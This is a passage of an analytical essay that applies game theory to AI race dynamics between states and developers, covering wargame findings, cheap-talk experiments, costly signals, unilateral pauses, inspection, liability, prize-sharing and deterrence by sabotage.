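Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing states and two representing companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

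When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. States tended to side with their own companies, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Often, several teams reached transformative AI on the final turn, so one unsafe system could spoil the outcome for everyone.

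Players negotiated, but usually late and under time pressure. Even when they reached an agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

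These findings are the facilitators' impressions, not counts of what happened. Three facilitators each listed what they had learned, using notes that covered only 17 of the 43 games. They then grouped their answers in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. All three had helped design the exercise, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

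The exercise's design also produced some of the racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they gave each team its own victory conditions. Those conditions can make racing while others hold back attractive even to someone who would not want to win a real race with the same consequences. The late betrayals may also have happened partly because players presumably know when a session is about to end, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

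The exercise does let its players bargain, spy, lie and threaten, which the other studies don't. Their secret cheating is a plausible warning about agreements that nobody can check. But a team might cheat out of greed or fear. To find out which, the facilitators would have to ask players who broke an agreement whether they would have kept it if they had been sure everyone else would.

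## Changing what rivals believe about each other

In an assurance game, each player will hold back once its confidence that its rivals will do the same rises above p*. Rivals can raise that confidence by talking, making conditional promises, giving something up, stopping first or admitting inspectors. Talking requires almost no sacrifice, while inspection can expose secrets that a developer or a government badly wants to keep.

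### Talk

A single message before play often lets people avoid a race they would otherwise fall into. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs play a stag hunt in which joint restraint was worth 1,000 to each player, racing was worth 800 whatever the other did, and holding back alone was worth nothing. Holding back was therefore the better choice only for a player who was at least 80% sure the other would do the same. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives the results for the last 11 of 22 rounds. Pairs who could not communicate never reached joint restraint. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90% did.

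The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises should be worthless in some stag hunts. In his example, T is 8, R is 9, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who plans to race gets 8 if the other holds back and 7 if the other races, so that player will promise restraint as readily as an honest one. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do". The experiment by Cooper and colleagues could not test this, because a player who planned to race got 800 whatever the other player did and so had nothing to gain by lying.

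Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran both kinds of game, with both players sending messages:

| | No gain from lying | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 900, 1000, 700, 0 |
| p* | 80% | 88% |
| Promised to hold back | 85% | 81% |
| Held back | 77% | 42% |
| Held back after both had promised | 96% | 50% |

Messages still helped in the game on the right, where only 19% held back without them. But players in that game had little reason to trust a pair of promises, while players in the other game had good reason to. The higher p* may explain part of the gap.

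Charness's own experiment, with 252 participants at a Barcelona university, gave results more favorable to talk. In each pair, one player passed the other a slip of paper stating an intended choice. The players had a reason to lie, as in Aumann's example, and p* ranged from 67% to 88% in three versions of the game. Senders promised restraint 95% of the time, and in about 90% of those cases both players then held back. Without messages, both players held back in between 13% and 21% of pairs.

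The effect largely disappeared when senders had to choose their move before writing the message. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that this order would matter. A player who has already decided to race can only gain by lying, but one who is still undecided can promise restraint, expect to be believed, and then have every reason to keep the promise. By the same reasoning, a government should talk to its rival before the rival has committed to a crash programme.

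Charness also tried the messages in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of senders promised restraint but only 12% of those kept their word. The two sets of results show that an observer can learn little from a promise about which game a rival is in. If the observer starts out thinking the two games are equally likely, hearing a promise of restraint should raise their estimate of the chance of an assurance game from 50% to only about 55%, because most senders make that promise in both games. Aumann's doubt also applies to AI developers, because in the LessWrong and RAND examples a developer that plans to race does better if its rival holds back.

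Talk may be more useful when the doubt is about whether the rival understands its own interests. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling describe a game in which one player can take a safe 10 or try for 11, but gets nothing from trying if the other player makes a choice that is bad for both of them. A player who was sure the other would choose sensibly would need no message. Without that certainty, many people would not risk 10 to gain 1, but a message that the other player intends to choose sensibly makes the risk look smaller. American and Chinese officials could remove this kind of doubt by describing the same danger to each other, even though neither side could prove that it intended to hold back.

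When players have reason to lie, a record of past conduct works better than a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared sending messages with seeing what the other player had done in the previous round. Seeing past actions worked better in games where theory gives players no reason to believe the messages.

### Promises with conditions

A player can promise to hold back on the condition that its rival does too. Katzke and Futerman argue that one credible promise like this would be enough to lead the other player to make the same one. In an assurance game, a player that keeps this promise is only doing what it would want to do anyway.

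If a pledge binds no one until every leading developer has signed, signing early carries no risk. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. But once the pledge takes effect, each developer has to trust the others not to break it.

Reputation gives some protection against that. Katzke and Futerman say that a public commitment binds a player weakly, through the credibility the player would lose by breaking it. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could make holding back the dominant strategy when a state's survival is at stake.

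The condition can also be hard to apply. For example, it may be unclear whether a rival that delays one model but continues its research has held back. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company with a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. It may therefore be harder to get a company to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one, even though the conditional pause commits it to less.

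Audiences may also miss that an offer is conditional. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both slow their training of new models. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead if America paused alone. A politician who makes a conditional offer may therefore lose as much political support as if it were unconditional.

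### Signals too expensive to fake

In Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance, a player can reveal its motives by giving something up. Trustworthy players have the payoffs of an assurance game, aggressive players have those of a prisoner's dilemma, and neither player knows the other's type. A concession is convincing if it is too large for an aggressive player to make just to appear trustworthy, but it must also be small enough for a trustworthy player to risk.

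A simplified version uses the payoffs from the opening tables and divides the competition into an opening step and the remainder. Trustworthy players hold back in the opening step, and aggressive ones race. If both held back, they trust each other in the remainder. Otherwise, both race. An aggressive player that fakes restraint gives up a payoff of 1 for the length of the opening step, and if it fools a trustworthy rival, it gets 3 instead of 1 for the remainder. The table gives the opening step's share of the whole competition.

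| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | Smallest step that an aggressive player won't fake | Largest step that a trustworthy player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 20% |
| 30% | 38% | 60% |
| 45% | 47% | 90% |

With these payoffs p* is 50%, so players in every row would race if they had to settle everything at once. As Kydd also concludes, an opening step of the right size lets trustworthy players identify each other even when they begin with very little trust. Suspicious rivals can risk only a small step, but that is enough, because an aggressive player who expects to meet another aggressive player has little hope of fooling anyone. Getting the size right is difficult. In the top row, the step has to be between 17% and 20%.

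Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whether or not the West did the same. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A Soviet Union that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks far more than one that only wanted to defend itself, so the cut was better evidence of peaceful intent than any speech. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, which a leader who wanted to dominate the region would have been even less willing to do.

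The Soviet economy was struggling, so an aggressive leader might also have wanted to save money on the army. That weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, since such a leader would presumably have made cuts elsewhere before giving up the tanks nearest to the West. Gorbachev could also give up tanks without fearing conquest, because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons. An AI developer that gives up its lead has no comparable protection.

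The sacrifice has to be greater for a developer that wants to race. A large donation to safety research would be the same sacrifice for either kind of developer. In the opening tables, an aggressive player and a trustworthy one both gain 2 by winning a rival's trust, so both would be willing to make the same donations. Moving chips and researchers away from building more capable AI is a greater sacrifice for a developer that wants to win, because that developer needs them more.

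Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to judge by this standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, an aggressive company could accept it too. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would be the stronger signal if the move lasts and outsiders can confirm it.

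### Moving first

A player that visibly holds back first needs to predict how its rival will respond, rather than what the rival would do unprompted. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B has the payoffs of an assurance game, and so would hold back if it saw A do so. But A sees only a 40% chance that B will hold back unprompted, because B distrusts A. If they choose at the same time and p* is 50%, A races. If A can stop visibly and wait for B's response, the relevant probability is 75%, so A should stop.

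The first mover can limit its loss by resuming if nobody follows. In the assurance game in the opening table, joint restraint is worth 3, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. If A pauses alone for the first tenth of the competition, it gets nothing for that period. If B then follows, A gets nine tenths of 3, or 2.7. If B doesn't, A resumes and gets 0.9, compared with 1 if it had never paused. The trial is worthwhile if B is more than about 6% likely to follow.

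That figure assumes A can resume where it left off. If falling behind during the trial halves the value of the rest of the race to A, a failed trial leaves A with only 0.45, and A needs to be about 24% sure that B will follow. If falling behind decides the race, the trial may not be worth making at all.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and then only as slowly as it could without losing.

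### The dispute over pausing alone

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a developer should stop even if nobody follows. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) had started the dispute on 31 October. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit.

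Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, would most like a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to get as far ahead as possible, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would spend the pause on alignment research, with help from AI that is almost superintelligent, and release their own superintelligence just before a less careful company could overtake them. A company that stops alone today gives up the lead this fallback depends on. Anthropic had made a similar point in June, warning that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, and expects that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies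 would catch up and companies would take more risks.

Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training on its own terms, which disrupts its work less than a negotiated pause would. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if others don't pause too. This is the trial described above, so the case for it depends on how likely rivals are to follow and how much of its lead the company would lose while waiting. Someone who thinks a few months would decide the race could still object, even though the company would resume training if rivals didn't follow.

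Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted what he called Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause will probably not happen and that the fallback accounts for much of the chance of a good outcome. He also agreed that the fallback would suffer if everyone who worries about AI stopped. But he expected that moderate pressure on companies to stop would help more than it hurt, even without a global pause. He also put the burden of proof on the builders, arguing that anyone needs "a damn good reason" to go on building something that might kill everyone.

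Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). His test, which he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The fallback fails this test because every company or country that believes it is on the good side could use the same argument to speed up. Buterin wrote that Alexander's careful plan is, in practice, the same as openly trying to dominate.

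Alexander's answer appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He repeated that he wanted a mutual pause, but said that if negotiations failed, the better side's next step should not be to surrender. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, for example, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Pace countered by imagining a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One state is secretly building an arsenal to threaten the others with extinction, and another starts building its own to seize power first. Pace asked whether anyone should reward the second state for its good intentions.

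The two nuclear analogies have different payoffs. In Alexander's, a country that disarms alone is worse off than one that stays armed, so P exceeds S and the countries need assurance. In Pace's, another arsenal brings extinction closer. If a second AI project adds enough danger in the same way, S exceeds P for the developer deciding whether to join, and it should stop even if its rival never does. Alexander and Decker think a careful company in the lead makes the outcome safer. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, for instance by showing whether progress at careful companies mostly speeds up the others or mostly gives the careful ones time.

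Other parts of the dispute are about timing, and people who agreed on every payoff could still disagree about them. Alexander wants to use up the lead at the last moment, when AI can help most with alignment research, while Lifland's group wants to pause now. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and someone who believes that has little reason to give up any of the lead today.

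Even if they agreed on the payoffs and the date, they would still disagree about the ethics, and no estimate of p* could settle that. Someone who thinks it wrong to build a machine that might kill everyone will refuse even if a worse company will build it instead, whereas Alexander judges the choice mainly by its results.

But Buterin's objection has a strategic side. A company that follows the fallback races now and promises to pause later. An aggressive company would also race now and could make the same promise. Rivals therefore learn nothing about a company's motives until the pause begins, when they would have the most to lose by trusting it.

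### Inspection

The agreement determines what inspectors have to detect. To check a ban on very large training runs, they must find the data centres and learn what the chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, thought national intelligence agencies could easily observe the construction of data centres on the scale a superintelligence project would need. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks, so that one might catch a project another missed. Katzke and Futerman warned that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

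Satellite images can't show whether a company is observing a waiting period before it uses a new model for its own research, because the same building and chips could be serving customers instead. Checking this requires inspectors inside the company with access to its records and staff. They also have to work quickly, because a longer observation lag raises p*.

Inspection only has to raise a player's confidence above p*, so it can miss some violations. Suppose A is 60% sure that B isn't racing, needs to be 80% sure, and knows that inspectors would catch a racer half the time. A clean report raises A's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, which isn't quite enough. If inspectors would catch a racer 63% of the time, a clean report is enough. The table shows how often inspectors must catch a racer, assuming that they never accuse an innocent player.

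| Confidence before inspection | p* = 50% | p* = 80% | p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | No inspection needed | 63% | 92% |
| 90% | No inspection needed | No inspection needed | 53% |

Weak inspection is therefore useful to rivals that already partly trust each other or can survive a mistake. Rivals with little trust and a high p* need inspection that almost never fails. For them, the easier measures are worth trying first, because each gain in confidence reduces how reliable inspection has to be.

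A wider gap between the payoffs for joint restraint (R) and a joint race (P) does not always lower p*. In the LessWrong example with a 20% chance of disaster, a player who comes to see losing as no better than disaster needs more confidence even though the gap grows from 1.8 to 5, because the loss from holding back alone grows even faster. Katzke and Futerman argue that p* falls as the gap widens, and conclude that verification of a ban on superintelligence could be far from perfect. But they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, so verification may have to be better than they suggest.

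Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman summarise, asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. They concluded that monitoring thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal enough to threaten its security. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns what else is there. A tour of an AI data centre could show a rival how to sabotage it, and an auditor who reads a company's research plans could learn its best ideas.

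The RAND example with a shared cost of 2 shows how exposing secrets can undo the benefit of inspection. In that example, T is 5.6, R is 6, P is 4 and S is 2.4, so p* is 80%. Suppose a country that holds back must admit inspectors, who expose secrets worth 0.2 to it, while a country that races keeps them out. R falls to 5.8 and S to 2.2, which raises p* to 90%. If the secrets are worth more than 0.4, R falls below T, and inspection turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

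How much inspectors must see depends partly on the technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found arms control easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would be distinct from ordinary AI and governments could keep its data centres separate from those that run military AI. This is less convincing where companies train their most advanced models to sell to the public, because inspectors would then be examining a company's main product. Rivals could still limit what they reveal to each other by using neutral inspectors who report only whether a developer has kept the agreement.

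### A rival that races anyway

All these measures assume that the rival wants to hold back. The clearest sign that it doesn't is that it keeps racing despite good proof of everyone else's restraint. There may be earlier signs, such as the rival raising a new objection each time the others meet its old one, or speeding up when it learns that they have stopped.

An analyst should check for innocent explanations for the rival's continued racing before giving up on the diagnosis. The rival may not trust the inspectors, particularly if the other side chose them. It may be racing against a third developer that nobody has inspected. It may need a few weeks to wind down a training run. If any of these is the reason, the rival will stop once somebody deals with the problem, for example by letting it choose the inspectors or bringing in the third developer.

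Suppose A starts out 80% sure that B is in an assurance game. A thinks a rival in that game would keep racing 10% of the time after being assured, because of delay or misunderstanding. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma, A thinks, would keep racing 90% of the time after the same assurance. If A assures B and B keeps racing, A's confidence that B is in an assurance game should fall to 31%. If A then removes B's stated objection and B still races, it should fall to about 5%.

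## Changing the payoffs

If a rival keeps racing despite good proof that everyone else has stopped, more proof is unlikely to help. The others then have to change what racing or holding back is worth to the rival. The same measures also help in an assurance game, because a player that gains less by racing needs less confidence in its rival before it holds back.

### Penalties for racing

In the LessWrong model with a 5% chance of disaster, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what happens if any player that races is penalized.

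| Expected penalty | T | R | P | S | Game | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | −1.05 | −1.4 | Assurance game | 78% |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.4 | Assurance game | 33% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.45 | −1.4 | Harmony | Not needed |

If the penalty for racing is above 0.5, racing alone is worse for a player than joint restraint. If it is above 0.95, a player does better to hold back even if its rival races. A penalty of 0.3 would leave both players worse off, because both would still race and incur it.

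These are expected penalties, so they depend on the chance of detection. If regulators catch half of all racers, the fine has to exceed 1 to create an assurance game and 1.9 to create harmony. Regulators also have to collect the fine before the racer wins, since the owner of the only superintelligence could refuse to pay.

Real proposals change different payoffs:

| Measure | Effect on a player's payoffs |
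|---|---|
| Licensing, with fines or shutdowns for unlicensed training | Lowers T and P |
| Liability for a disaster | Lowers T, and lowers P by about half as much |
| Waiting periods that bind everyone | Lowers T and raises S |
| Sharing the winner's gains | Lowers T and raises S |
| Chip sales that depend on restraint | Lowers T and P |
| Threatened sabotage | Lowers T and raises S |
| Evidence that AI is more dangerous | Lowers T, P and S |

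Licensing is the closest to a simple penalty, because a regulator can stop an unlicensed training run halfway and the developer then loses what it has already spent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would apply the same idea to states. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation in a training run, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People would keep today's AI applications, so countries would give up less by joining.

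A mandatory waiting period shrinks the head start a racer can gain. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 1.6. If a waiting period cut that chance to 60%, the gain would fall to 0.8. Racing would no longer be worth its cost, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game with a p* of 80%.

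Liability is harder to make large enough. In the worked example, a developer that races alone has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, so it would prefer to hold back only if its liability exceeded 10, which is more than it loses from the disaster itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that, in its own model, liability can stop premature deployment once it reaches twice one player's loss from the disaster. In the worked example, a liability of 18 would create an assurance game with a p* of 56%.

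No company can pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption* concedes that damages may be impossible to collect, but argues that liability still deters developers beforehand because they can't tell whether a failure would be survivable. This only partly solves the problem, because if courts would survive only a third of disasters, the liability would have to be three times as large to deter as much. Courts could instead punish smaller accidents, which are more common and leave someone able to sue. If racing carried a 30% chance of such an accident, a liability of about 1.7 would be enough.

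### Sharing the prize

Halving the value of winning lowers the catastrophe threshold from 10% to about 5.3%. That isn't quite enough if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, because racing alone would still have a payoff of 0.025. Making defeat milder without making victory less valuable doesn't help in this model.

Sharing the prize lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's. If the winner has to give the loser 60% of its prize, the payoff from racing alone is −0.07 and the game is an assurance game with a p* of 84%. The players make the same choices as they would under a penalty of 0.57. But if they race anyway, sharing leaves them better off than a penalty would, because one of them receives what the other gives up. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, the first country giving the second 2 of its 10 is enough.

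*Strategic Preemption* suggests windfall clauses, under which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any enormous gains. It recommends combining them with liability, since windfall clauses reduce the reward for being first and liability raises the cost of deploying unsafe AI. It also argues that sharing the gains can help stabilize the last stage of a race, when an agreement that relies on verification alone becomes unstable because a developer may abandon it to try to win.

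A promise to share the prize helps only if it can be enforced after someone has won. A court may be able to hold a company to a windfall clause, but it could not do the same to a state whose AI can defeat every other army. Shrinking the prize before anyone wins would be safer. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would do this partly by making research public. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. A country would then have little chance to build a secret lead, though outsiders to the deal could use the research too.

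### Penalties that fall on one side

A treaty that sets the same penalty for everyone can still be unequal if it is enforced unevenly. NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, argues that AI rules would bind the United States more tightly than China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement. Suppose American developers who race always incur a penalty of 1.2, but Chinese developers who race incur it a quarter of the time. Holding back is now dominant for the Americans, but the expected penalty for the Chinese is only 0.3, so they race. The Americans get −1.4, the worst payoff in the original game. NIPP's objection is therefore serious, but it applies to unequal enforcement, because the same penalty would stop both sides if it were enforced equally.

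Export controls on chips lower China's payoffs whether it races or holds back, so they don't necessarily change its choice. Stopping chip sales would work as a penalty for racing if the United States sold China chips while it kept an agreement to hold back and stopped if it broke the agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the two governments to keep export controls out of their AI talks and discuss only technical risks that both face. This may protect the talks, but it also prevents the governments from using them to trade chips for restraint.

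A penalty on racing that applied only to China would have another problem, because the United States would still race. With a penalty of 0.6, China would hold back if it were confident enough that the United States would. But the United States would remain in a prisoner's dilemma and race, so China would race too and incur the penalty. With a penalty above 0.95, China would hold back and the United States would race alone. An American government that wanted to win would try to arrange that outcome, so China would have good reason to suspect that motive even if Washington only wanted safety.

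Controls also widen the leader's lead, which has mixed results in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The table uses the same settings as before (V = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| Capability gap | Cost of lost control is 2 | Cost of lost control is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both need assurance | Both need assurance |
| 0.1 | Both race | Both hold back |
| 0.2 | Leader holds back, laggard races | Both hold back |

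If the states fear a catastrophe enough, a wider gap makes restraint easier, because the leader no longer needs to trust the laggard. If they fear it less, a wider gap makes the leader less inclined to race but the laggard more inclined. Controls do more good if they limit what the laggard can gain from racing. At a gap of 0.1, halving the boost the laggard gets from racing lowers the level of catastrophic harm at which it would join a pause from 2.8 to about 1.6. A chip shortage may both widen the gap and limit the boost from racing, so its overall effect on the laggard is uncertain.

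### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains, and suggests that such a standoff may develop by default.

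Suppose that in the worked example each side can wreck the other's project 80% of the time, independently and without starting a war.

| What a wrecked project costs its owner | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the chance to win | 0.1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A further 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.28 | Harmony |

Unlike a fine, sabotage protects the player that held back, raising its payoff against a racer from −1.4 to −0.28. But in the first row, a racer has nothing to lose by trying. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection to MAIM, pointing out that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on defences,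 leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The spending on defences could deter a racer if it were large enough.

Other critics doubt that states would carry out the threat. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the example, sabotage is worth 1.12 to a player whose rival is racing. If a nuclear war would be as bad as an AI disaster, the player should not strike when the chance of starting a nuclear war is above about 12%. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise easier targets, such as poorly protected company networks and fragile chip supply chains. Covert attacks on these might delay a project with much less risk of war, but it is less clear that they could stop a whole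 country's effort.

The saboteur also has to know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the basic description of the rivalry but objects that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress. Mistakes matter because sabotage deters racing only if holding back makes a state safer. In the second row of the table, if a restrained state has a 60% chance of being wrecked by mistake, it does no better than a state that races alone.

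Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, and argue that deterrence can also work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a stable world. But autonomy in research can increase gradually. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents, and a rival would have trouble saying which further increase justified an attack.

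Better defences can make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and disperse and protect their own. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, winning is worth less and there is less reason to attack. But if one advance could settle the race, the promise would be very hard to keep. Root finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes competition more intense and less stable, although growing shared dangers could eventually make cooperation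 possible.

Plan A tries to use an agreement to make sabotage reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that each country would move its chips to licensed data centres and let the other's auditors inspect them. Under the enforcement scheme described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular permission from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would need the same permission from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could shut off the violator's chips and destroy its data centres.

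The plan depends so heavily on this threat because, as Forethought explains, a long slowdown could build up the conditions for a sudden burst of progress that whoever broke the deal could set off. The payoff from racing alone can therefore grow during a pause, and a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite seizure or a hasty attack during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has relied on weapons that can survive a first strike.

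### Evidence of danger

If both leaders come to believe that the chance of disaster is 12% instead of 5%, the worked example becomes an assurance game even without a penalty. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a recommendation that AI companies publish what they know about the trends and risks in automating their own research, so that outside experts can make forecasts. This could inform the leaders' beliefs about the risk.

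Both sides have to accept the evidence, since a leader who still thinks the chance is 5% will race. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for a shared assessment of the danger and ways to verify commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where adversaries held back because they recognised a common danger. The convention also shows why verification matters, since the Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

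A serious accident might persuade leaders faster than a report. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows from its assumption that a player can't reduce the danger by waiting. In the LessWrong model, an accident that moved both leaders' estimates past 10% would change the game. Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents caused by haste could also provoke a public backlash that stalls development, leaving little advantage in racing.

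An accident can also reveal how powerful AI has become. If the accident convinced leaders that winning was worth 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 18%, and leaders with an estimate of 12% would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When safety research makes racing more attractive

Research that makes AI safer can have the opposite effect from evidence of danger. Suppose the research lowers the chance of disaster in the worked example from 12% to 8%.

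| Chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Assurance game |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.64 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If the players were racing anyway, the research clearly helps, because it cuts the chance of disaster from 12% to 8%. If they were holding back, it leads them into a race with an 8% chance of disaster where there had been none. So the research raises the overall danger if the chance that they would otherwise have held back was more than one in three. At a 12% risk, each player has to be 81% sure that the other will hold back before doing the same, so restraint was far from certain.

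Fudenberg and Koh find instead that faster safety progress favours restraint. In their two-firm example, the hazard is a constant 0.4 whenever capability is above the safety threshold. If the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, each firm's profits are worth 0.417 if both race and 0.4 if both pace, so the firms prefer to race. If the threshold rises at 0.7 of the maximum speed, racing is still worth 0.417, but pacing is now worth 0.435 and becomes an equilibrium.

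The models differ in who benefits from safety research. In the LessWrong model, players who hold back build nothing, so safer methods raise the value of racing while the value of restraint stays at 0. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace keep developing AI as fast as safety allows, so faster safety research lets them earn more without danger. Joint restraint would beat racing alone in the LessWrong model if the research also let the players develop AI carefully together and each valued that at 0.3, since racing alone is worth 0.2 at an 8% chance of disaster.

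Safety research is therefore more likely to encourage restraint if developers have to go slowly to benefit from it, as with tests that take months. A technique that a racer can add in an afternoon makes racing safer without making restraint more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can advance, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

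### Whether the penalties are the right size

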